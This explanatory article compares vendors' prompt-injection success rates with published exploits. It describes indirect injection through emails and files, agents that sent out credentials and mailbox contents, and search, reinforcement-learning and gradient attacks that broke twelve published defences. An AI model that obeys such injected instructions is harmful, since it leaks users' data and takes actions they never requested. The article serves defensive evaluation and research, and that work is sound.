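# Low reported attack success rates and working exploits: two kinds of evidence about prompt injection

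## Prompt injection, success rates and exploits: what is being compared

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and generates more of it. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model processes, and the model follows them even though its user or developer did not intend it to. The term dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

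Prompt injection mattered less when models only answered questions in a chat window. Companies now sell agents, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes as models that plan a task, act, look at the result and continue until the task is done. An agent may have access to someone's inbox, files and company accounts. These companies test their agents against prompt injection and often publish attack success rates of a few percent or less, but security researchers keep publishing attacks that work on the same products.

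### How an email becomes a command

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains a paragraph about an invoice and then a sentence telling the assistant to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A vulnerable model may forward them, whereas a human secretary would treat the sentence as something the stranger wrote and might mention it in the summary as odd.

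*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) divides the input into a trusted prompt, which states the task, and untrusted data, which comes from outside. A person sees the difference at once, but the model receives both as one run of text. As David C explains, the model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and nothing in this operation marks one passage as an instruction and another as data. Developers can wrap the data in labels or train the model to give the prompt priority. These measures make an injected instruction less likely to work, but they don't guarantee that the model will treat the data only as data.

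Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, makes this comparison in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because in both cases instructions arrive through a channel meant for data. David C accepts the similarity but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass data to the database in a form it can't run as a command. Language models have no equivalent and may never get one. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can trick into using its privileges on their behalf. On that view, the sensible response is to limit what the model can do.

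Direct and indirect prompt injection differ in who supplies the instructions. In direct prompt injection, as NIST defines it, the attacker is the system's primary user, who might, for instance, try to override rules that the developer set. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, email, file or tool result, and the user is often the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. They pointed out that an attacker can plant instructions in many places, including a page that a search will retrieve, text that human readers can't see, code in a public repository and even an image. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by a third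 party, which excludes cases where a user gets a chatbot to break its developer's rules.

Some cases are hard to classify as direct or indirect injection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic classes this as direct injection because the text arrived through the user. But Greshake and colleagues had listed a very similar trick, in which the victim pastes in text copied from an attacker's website, as a way to deliver indirect injection. Safeguards that compare an action with the user's request could not catch the attack, because the user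 had in effect requested the action. A test made up only of poisoned web pages and emails would also have missed it.

### From the model to the product

Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. A slightly different division makes it easier to follow an attack through a product.

The model generates text, including requests to use a tool. Safeguards are protections added around the model, such as a classifier (a program that sorts text into suspect and harmless) that screens incoming content or proposed actions. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, permissions, memory and access to data. In the email example, the harness fetches the messages, places them in the model's input and carries out the model's request to forward any of them. Anthropic counts guardrails as part of the harness, but it is useful to treat safeguards separately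 because a tester can switch them off and leave the rest running. Connected data is whatever the harness lets the model read, such as the inbox, a shared drive or the open web. The ways out are the routes by which information or commands leave the product, such as sent mail, a web request or a file upload.

A prompt injection attack succeeds only if it reaches the model, the model follows its instructions, and following them has an effect. A stranger's email reaches an email assistant easily, because anyone can write to an inbox. Whether the model follows the instructions depends on its training, on the wording of the email and partly on chance. The effect depends on the assistant's permissions. If it can read mail but can't send anything, the worst outcome is probably a bad summary.

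OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from security engineering for what an attacker needs. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI has therefore added a check for when ChatGPT would send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. With this check, an injection can manipulate the model without exposing the user's data.

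Conversely, a channel-level flaw, a weakness in the paths by which data or commands enter or leave an agent, can turn one lapse by the model into a serious leak. A test that records only whether the model obeyed measures only the middle step of an attack. It may overstate the danger of a product that tightly controls what leaves it, or understate the danger of one whose controls have a gap. The middle step also varies with the setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, has separate sections on robustness to prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use.

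### What a success rate measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks in a given test that reach the attacker's goal. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes one such test. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the data the agent encounters while doing it contains an attack that directs the agent to a malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. CAISI ran its scenarios in AgentDojo, a public test framework with simulated office, travel, Slack and banking environments.

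The same test results can correctly be reported as different success rates, depending on what is counted, and the choice of scenarios also affects the rates. Say a tester builds 20 scenarios and makes 10 attempts at each, for a total of 200. Six attempts succeed, four in one scenario and one each in two others. The attempt-level rate is 6 out of 200, or 3%. The scenario-level rate, which counts a scenario as broken if at least one attempt succeeds, is 3 out of 20, or 15%. Both rates would have been zero if the tester had left out those three scenarios, while testing only those three would have given an attempt-level rate of 20% and a scenario-level rate of 100%.

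An average success rate can also hide differences in harm. CAISI tested five malicious tasks, ranging from sending an untrusted recipient an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks ranged from well below to well above that. One of the tasks that often succeeded was running a malicious script, which is serious because a script can enable many further attacks.

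A large number of attacks does not mean a large variety. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports on an experiment in which one automated tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. Researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then attacked it with methods that were new to it. At its worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The sample is small and the researchers had picked the tasks for their weakness, but three of the four set-ups showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to repetition, as the tools kept rewording a few tricks.

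There is no agreed procedure for making these choices. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the field had no rigorous, standardised way to compare agents' resistance to prompt injection, and that each company used its own methods without independent verification.

### What an exploit shows

An exploit is an attack shown to work on a particular product in a stated version and configuration. A good exploit report names the product, states what the attacker needed and what the user had to do, and describes the result. It often includes the vendor's response.

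A January 2026 case described by Simon Willison, a software developer who logs prompt injection cases, closely resembles the email example. A user asked the email assistant Superhuman AI to summarize recent mail. Instructions in one untrusted message led the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to a form the attacker controlled. The data could get out because a rule let the product load images from a Google domain. Superhuman treated the report as a high-priority incident and issued a fix.

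Exploits can have success rates too. OpenAI reproduces an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025, and notes that it worked 50% of the time in testing with one particular user request. That 50% describes a single attack repeated under fixed conditions, so it differs from an ASR across a test set, even though both may be called attack success rates.

An attack success rate is an average over a chosen set of attacks, while an exploit shows that at least one attack works. Even if none of a thousand tested attacks succeeds, an attack outside that set may work, and a single exploit provides very little information about how often other attacks would succeed. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, states that in computer security generally, observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure.

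Herley's argument is also a problem for the exploit hunters. If nothing could count as evidence that a product is safe, then the claim that it is unsafe can't be refuted, and so it can't help a buyer choose between two products or a developer choose between two defences. To compare them, somebody has to measure how often attacks succeed and decide how to measure it.

### Static, transferred and adaptive attacks

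Those choices include how closely the attacks are tailored to their target. The least tailored option is a static attack set, a list fixed before the test and not adapted to the system being tested. A static set is easy to run and to repeat on a new model, but it becomes less informative over time because developers can train against attacks they have already seen.

A transferred attack is one developed against one model and then tried unchanged on another. Its chance of success depends on how much the two models have in common. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that had worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A low success rate for attacks developed against a weaker model is therefore weak evidence of how secure a more robust model is.

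An adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes the attack according to the defence and its responses. Working with Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI developed new attacks against one version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on others it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

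Adaptive attackers also differ in how many tries they get, what they know about the defence and whether they are people or programs. Once someone saves an adaptive attack and adds it to a list, it is a static attack for every model tested afterwards.

### Why the evidence seems to conflict

Anthropic's engineering post on containing Claude includes both kinds of evidence. Anthropic gives an attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% on single attempts in an outside benchmark, and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. The same post describes an exploit in which instructions hidden in a file got Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent, to send a user's files out through a domain that its network filter allowed. Similarly, in the summer of 2026, an attack on Claude Code was published within weeks after a test in which all 720 attempts failed. Both kinds of evidence can be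 accurate, because a product can resist nearly every attack in a test and still fall to one that a determined researcher builds for it.

That both can be true does not explain why they come apart in a given case. There are at least five candidate explanations, and more than one may apply to the same product:

- The attacks differ. A test set may consist of known techniques, while an exploit often depends on a new one.
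- The attackers differ in skill, patience and budget. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find.
- Testers and researchers may be looking at different parts of the product. A rate for the model alone leaves out the safeguards, which may stop an attack, and the ways out, which may have flaws of their own.
- The counting differs. One figure may give the share of attempts that succeed, another the share of scenarios broken after many attempts, and an exploit report needs only one success.
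- The versions differ. Vendors retrain models and patch products, so an exploit may concern a release that is no longer on sale, and a test may predate a feature that opened a new way in.

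## Vendor tests on fixed sets of attacks

AI companies publish many results from fixed sets of attacks in system cards, documents released with a new model that describe how the company tested it.

### How a fixed test works

A tester starts by collecting attacks, which may come from staff, an automated attacker or a contest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that places attacks already known to the company in the output of tools. Gray Swan, a security company, took the attacks for its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark from a contest that followed the one reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic, which helped build the benchmark, explains in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that participants attacked leading models in 28 scenarios. The builders then removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks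 that worked well across the target models.

Each attack also needs a scenario, such as a simulated inbox containing the stranger's message and a request to summarise the morning's mail. Gray Swan's scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use (operating a graphical interface).

Next, the tester decides what counts as success. In the email example, an attack could succeed either when the model tries to forward the messages or only when they reach the outside address. The second rule gives a lower success rate for the same behaviour whenever something blocks the mail. In the Gray Swan scenarios, the attacker tries to cause serious and irreversible results, such as stolen data, deleted files, a compromised system or an unintended payment.

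The tester then runs the model, with or without safeguards. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards and its rivals' models through their public endpoints, which may have included safeguards. The tester also chooses how much the model reasons. Every model in Anthropic's comparison used extended thinking, whereas OpenAI ran the safety tests for an August update of GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way.

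Finally, the tester summarizes thousands of outcomes in one number. That number may be the share of attacks that succeeded or the share that the model resisted, and it may describe one attempt or several. The Gray Swan figures give the chance that at least one attack works within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI's longest-running test concerned connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services such as a mail account. A second test used stronger attacks of much the same format, aimed at search and function-calling (the model's requests to run a piece of software). A score of 1 is perfect on both. OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, a family made up of the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the fast, low-cost Luna, has these results:

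| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4-thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | no score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

The GPT-5.5 row doesn't match the score OpenAI published when it released the model. According to the news site VentureBeat, the April card gave GPT-5.5 a connector score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, GPT-5.5's failure rate fell from 3.7% in April to 0.05% or less in July. OpenAI says its comparison figures come from recent snapshots of older models and may differ from earlier cards, so the most likely reason is that the July figure comes from a newer version of GPT-5.5.

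OpenAI gives no number of attacks for either test, which makes a perfect score hard to interpret. If none of *n* independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which is 6% for 50 attacks and 0.06% for 5,000. This estimate also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test.

The August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives the new version of Sol 1.000 on connectors. It also describes the harder search and function-calling attacks but gives no scores for them. A month later, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI dropped both tests because it said recent models had saturated them, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to tell models apart. That was plainly true of connectors. The last published scores on the harder test were between 0.897 and 0.946, and OpenAI didn't publish one for Astra.

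OpenAI now reports results from GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models, instead of these tests. GPT-Red writes its own attacks, so they aren't strictly a fixed set, although it controls only one message in each final attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for Sol, so its failure rate was about one-eighteenth of Sol's. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks.

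The figures for the two smaller models in Astra's family are less certain. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, both taken from a blog's analysis of the system card. GPT-6 Luna's result would be slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Luna's, but OpenAI states that both models improved substantially on their predecessors. Either the test changed between the two system cards or one of the secondhand numbers is wrong.

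### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan's benchmark uses the same attacks on every company's models, so it comes closest to a common measure. Anthropic reports that an attacker had a 0.2% chance of breaking Claude Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. For the previous Opus model, Opus 4.8, the chances were 0.5% and 5.5%. The chance within 15 attempts was 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on this benchmark.

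Other companies' models did considerably worse. Muse Spark had the best result among them, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for 15, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 20.8%. Terra's rate was 30.4% and Luna's was 43.9%.

If the testers ran each of the 1,130 attacks once, a rate of 0.2% would be about two successes, Opus 4.8's 0.5% about six, and Sol's rate about 35. With so few successes, the difference between the two Claude models could be partly luck, but luck would not explain Sol's much higher rate.

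OpenAI published results from a larger version of the benchmark in its Astra card, using 1,810 attacks from contests in the first half of 2026. The estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Meta, Google and Microsoft

Meta's best-known result is for LlamaFirewall, a safeguard that combines PromptGuard 2, a classifier, with AlignmentCheck, which audits what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that the two together cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, and 1.75% of 97 isn't a whole number, so the rate presumably covers a larger number of runs in which testers paired tasks with attacks.

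The result is good evidence that the safeguard stops most of the attacks in a well-known public set, but it is less clear how well it would work against new ones. CAISI's experiment, which also used AgentDojo but didn't test LlamaFirewall, showed that newly written attacks can be much more effective than the public ones.

VentureBeat found that Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection without giving a number. Google also published a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. The report covers red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses), but prompt injection isn't one of its areas. Anthropic's chart of Gray Swan results includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a warning that its figure isn't directly comparable. Contestants had attacked that model when they produced the attacks, which puts it at a disadvantage.

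PromptArmor, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the result, states in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one in which any attack has worked on Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer Google model. If that is right, the model had resisted every attack in the other known benchmarks before PromptArmor wrote a new one.

Microsoft wasn't among the four companies that VentureBeat compared, which were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

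### Why the rates can be low without anyone cheating

A company can follow its procedure honestly and still get a success rate well below what a capable attacker would achieve. One reason is that old attacks become less effective against newer models. TechRepublic mentions a technique that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A test set full of such techniques would show a large and real improvement, but attackers would have switched to other techniques.

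OpenAI's results on jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to give help that it should refuse, show how much the choice of attacks can skew a comparison between models. On one part of a fixed set, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI warns that the low scores were expected, because attacker models had written the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models. Prompt injection sets collected from successful attacks on older models have the same bias. They make those models look worse than random attacks would, and they include no attacks developed against newer models.

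Gray Swan's way of choosing attacks adds a subtler bias. The builders kept attacks that transferred well between models, which makes sense for a benchmark that many companies will use. But they would have tended to discard attacks that exploit a quirk of one model, even though those attacks are useful to someone targeting a single product.

Training is another reason, since the test attacks may closely resemble the training attacks even if none is identical. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to improve the defences of GPT-5.6 and continued the approach with Astra, and it also uses GPT-Red to test both. In the jailbreak test, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had produced none of the training data, but it describes no such precaution for prompt injection.

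Gray Swan's outside benchmark offers a rough check on whether the improvement is specific to GPT-Red's style. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the failure rate fell by a factor of 18 against GPT-Red and about three on Gray Swan's attacks. The two ratios aren't on the same scale, since the second is for 15 attempts, but we would expect a smaller gain on outside attacks if some of the improvement were specific to GPT-Red. Astra still clearly improved on attacks that OpenAI hadn't written, so the training can't have taught it only to recognise GPT-Red.

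The original Gray Swan set has only 28 scenarios, with about 40 attacks each, so it samples ways of wording an attack much more thoroughly than jobs an agent might do. The average may also hide a high-risk scenario. If all scenarios count equally, a 2.0% average could mean a 2% risk in each, or a 56% risk in one and none in the other 27. In the second case, the average would understate the risk for a company whose agents mostly do work like that one scenario.

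The last reason is that testers often run the model without the rest of the product. Anthropic's Gray Swan results were measured without the probes that many of its products use to inspect tool results before the model acts on them, which probably make the product safer than the figure suggests. Other parts of the harness may make it less safe. Cross reports that in May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents, that allowed a prompt injection to trigger unauthorised code. The weakness was in how the framework connected the model's output to system tools, so a fixed test of the model alone would have missed it, however many attacks the test contained.

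### What fixed sets are good for

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". It still reports results from them alongside adaptive tests of coding, computer use and browsing, and there are good reasons to do so.

A fixed set of attacks holds the attacker constant. When people attack a new model and fail more often than last time, the model may have improved, or the attackers may have been less skilled or less interested. With the same 1,130 attacks and the same settings, a higher failure rate must come from the model or from chance, so the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is easy to interpret.

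A saved list is also easy to rerun, so a developer can try it on every snapshot of a model and with each safeguard switched on or off. The LlamaFirewall result depends on this kind of comparison. Repeated runs can also catch regressions without the help of a skilled attacker. GPT-5.5's drop from 0.998 to 0.963 in April was small, but it showed that a newer model was falling for attacks an older one had resisted, which is worth fixing.

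Fixed sets of attacks show real progress over several releases. On OpenAI's harder test, the score rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1-thinking to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the failure rate from 58% to 9%. Claude models also improved on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. That benchmark appears to be Agent Red Teaming, which Anthropic has since retired because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

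A bad result on a fixed set is also more informative than a good one. GPT-5.6 Luna's 43.9% attack success rate within 15 attempts means that someone who could only reuse existing attacks would have a fair chance of success. Doing well on a fixed set is a minimum requirement, and a model that does badly isn't ready for untrusted content without strong controls.

Fixed sets of attacks become less useful as models saturate them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests of robustness, and Anthropic reports the same of Claude on most public benchmarks. When a company replaces a saturated test, the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. For example, OpenAI's cards include no common test on which readers could compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.1.

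### Why the vendors' figures don't form a ranking

GPT-5.6 Sol has at least seven published results for prompt injection. Converted into attack success rates, they look like this:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Connectors, known attacks | 0.05% or less |
| GPT-Red, direct attacks | about 0.05% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, one attempt | 3.1% |
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 3.77% |
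| Search and function-calling, stronger known attacks | 9.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |

All of these figures can be correct. A salesperson at OpenAI could cite the top row, and a rival could cite the bottom one. When two vendors each publish a single figure, a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or from which figure each vendor chose to publish.

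Some of the spread in results comes from the surface, the part of the product through which the attack arrives. VentureBeat's main example compares GPT-5.5's connector score of 0.963 with Claude Opus 4.8's 31.5% attack success rate in a browser test with adaptive attackers and no safeguards. The first number covers known attacks through connectors, and the second covers new attacks through web pages. The scales also differ, since higher is better for OpenAI's score but worse for Anthropic's rate. Converting 0.963 to a failure rate of 3.7% puts both numbers on the same scale, but they still measure different attacks on different surfaces.

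Differences in safeguards make the figures even harder to compare. Meta's 1.75% was measured with a safeguard in place, Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5 was measured without safeguards, and OpenAI says the version of Astra in its Gray Swan test had them enabled. Buyers also need to know whether the version they will use includes the safeguards. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's low browser rate with safeguards applies to Anthropic's own products, and that developers who use the model through the API don't get those protections.

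The number of attempts can change a result by a factor of ten, as it does for Opus 5. Results for the same number of attempts may still come from different sets of attacks. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are both Gray Swan results for 15 attempts, but Astra was tested on a larger set. Sol's rate was 20.0% on the smaller set and 27.0% on the larger, so results under the same model name can differ between the two tests. The extra attacks may be harder to resist, or the tests may have used different versions or safeguards. Scaling Astra's figure down by the same proportion wouldn't make the comparison much more reliable, because an attack that works on one model may fail on another.

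Different tests can even reverse the order of models from one company. Against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, Luna was the most resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models and Sol the least. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol was the most resistant and Luna by far the least, with more than twice Sol's attack success rate. If results can differ this much for closely related models, a ranking of different companies' models based on different tests has very little to support it.

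Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Opus 5 to be successfully attacked within 15 attempts comes from testing both models on the same set of attacks with the same number of attempts. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but the set-up doesn't seem to favour it, because Opus 5 ran without safeguards while Sol may have had some. Other model developers also helped to build the benchmark. OpenAI's own published Gray Swan figure for Sol, on the larger set, was higher than the one Anthropic had reported.

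## Experiments in which the attacker adapts

A fixed set of attacks can't show what happens when an attacker sees an attempt fail and tries something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment on this question, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The paper's 14 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have little to gain from making language models look easy to attack.

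### How an attack improves

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop of four steps: propose attacks, score how close each came to the goal, select the most promising, and update the method.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker. A gradient attack calculates which changes to the text would make the model more likely to give the response the attacker wants. It needs some access to the model's internal calculations, and the researchers consider it unreliable for text, so they used it against only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model proposes an attack, receives the response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 of these sessions for each test case and used the scores to retrain the attacking model.

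In the search attack, one language model rewrites some candidates from a pool, and another grades the results from 1 to 10. The attack could use up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Scoring each attempt is the hard part of the loop. In the email example, the assistant either forwards the messages or it doesn't, so a near miss and a hopeless attempt both count as failures, and the attacker can't tell which came closer. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind's researchers ran into this problem when they attacked their own company's model. For one of their attacks, they measured how much editing would turn the model's response into the tool call that the attacker wanted.

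A poor scoring rule can also produce false successes. Against one defence, Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score but revealed almost nothing about the defence. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none relied on a weakness in the scoring.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

The 12 defences belong to four families. Prompting defences add something to the model's input. Spotlighting marks off trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, and RPO adds a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks. A second family trains the model on examples of attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign do this for prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers does it for jailbreaks. The third family consists of filters, which are separate classifiers: Protect AI's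 detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

The last family of defenses relies on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a hidden key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags an injection if the agent makes any of the same tool calls.

AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences for agents, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and search raised it to 96%. Search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, a lower rate than against the other filters. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case against StruQ, Circuit Breakers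 and Data Sentinel. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, compared with 96% for the gradient attack.

Those headline figures mostly come from the weaker of the models that Nasr and colleagues tested. Their full results for two commercial models, on a selection of AgentDojo scenarios, are more varied:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
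|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With no defence in place, the search attack broke three-quarters of the scenarios on GPT-5 Mini. The static attacks broke none, with or without a defence, so someone who had only those results would conclude that the model needed no defence and that all seven defences were equally good.

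Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences made the models no more robust. That seems right for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. With about 80 scenarios, that drop is probably too large to be due to chance. The researchers believe a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

Training also seems to have slowed the attacker down. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The retraining cut the success rate of static attacks from 35% to 5%, but the rate for search only fell from 100% to 96%. In the scenarios that search did break, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37, which is a small increase for an attacker prepared to make 800.

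Some of the filters that offered protection also interfered with ordinary work. With PIGuard or Protect AI's detector in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. PromptGuard hardly affected ordinary work, but it did little to stop the search attack. Meta's low attack success rate for LlamaFirewall came from PromptGuard combined with AlignmentCheck. This experiment didn't test that combination, so its PromptGuard result doesn't carry over to it.

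Keeping the design of the MELON defense secret would have helped a little, but most of the attacks worked anyway. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the researchers supplied a full description.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues compared the search attack with the human competitors on 29 scenarios. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one competitor succeeded in every scenario.

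The 100% figure is for all the participants combined, not for one skilled person. Hundreds of people could attack a scenario, while the program had a single run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two broke fewer than the program did. So the human advantage came at least partly from the number of people, and several independent runs of the program might have narrowed it. As a group, though, the people needed fewer queries than the program to break the same share of scenarios.

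### What the experiment leaves open

Most of the 12 defences were research projects, and Nasr and colleagues mainly tested them one at a time. A commercial agent may combine a model trained against injections with filters on incoming text, checks on outgoing actions and a request for the user's approval. The researchers report that their attacks got past combinations of filters, but filters are more similar to one another than to an approval step. The researchers also ran the attacks on benchmark tasks, where a successful injection might only send a harmless email to the wrong person.

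The attackers had generous conditions. When the search attack faced a filter, it could see the filter's confidence score, which many products would hide. The researchers deliberately allowed a large budget because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of commodity processors. This is the usual standard in computer security, but a company deciding whether criminals are likely to attack its email assistant also needs to know what resources an attack would require.

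They also left out defences in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted content. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have failed automatically in most of the chosen scenarios. Such agents can do fewer jobs, since many require reading something before deciding what to do. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that recent research has converged on enforcing security outside the model instead of training the model to refuse. The 12 broken defences are poor evidence about how well that approach works.

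### When a model has learned the old attacks

Google's experiment shows how a vendor could mislead itself. Shi and colleagues report tests in which a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation containing hidden text. The text is meant to make the model pass on private data, such as a passport number from earlier in the conversation. The attacker doesn't know the number or what the user has said, so an attack counts as strong only if the same text works across many conversations that weren't used to develop it.

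Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one of three automated methods succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with the responses the model should have given. In a test of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. When the researchers used the same methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best attack succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the second test.

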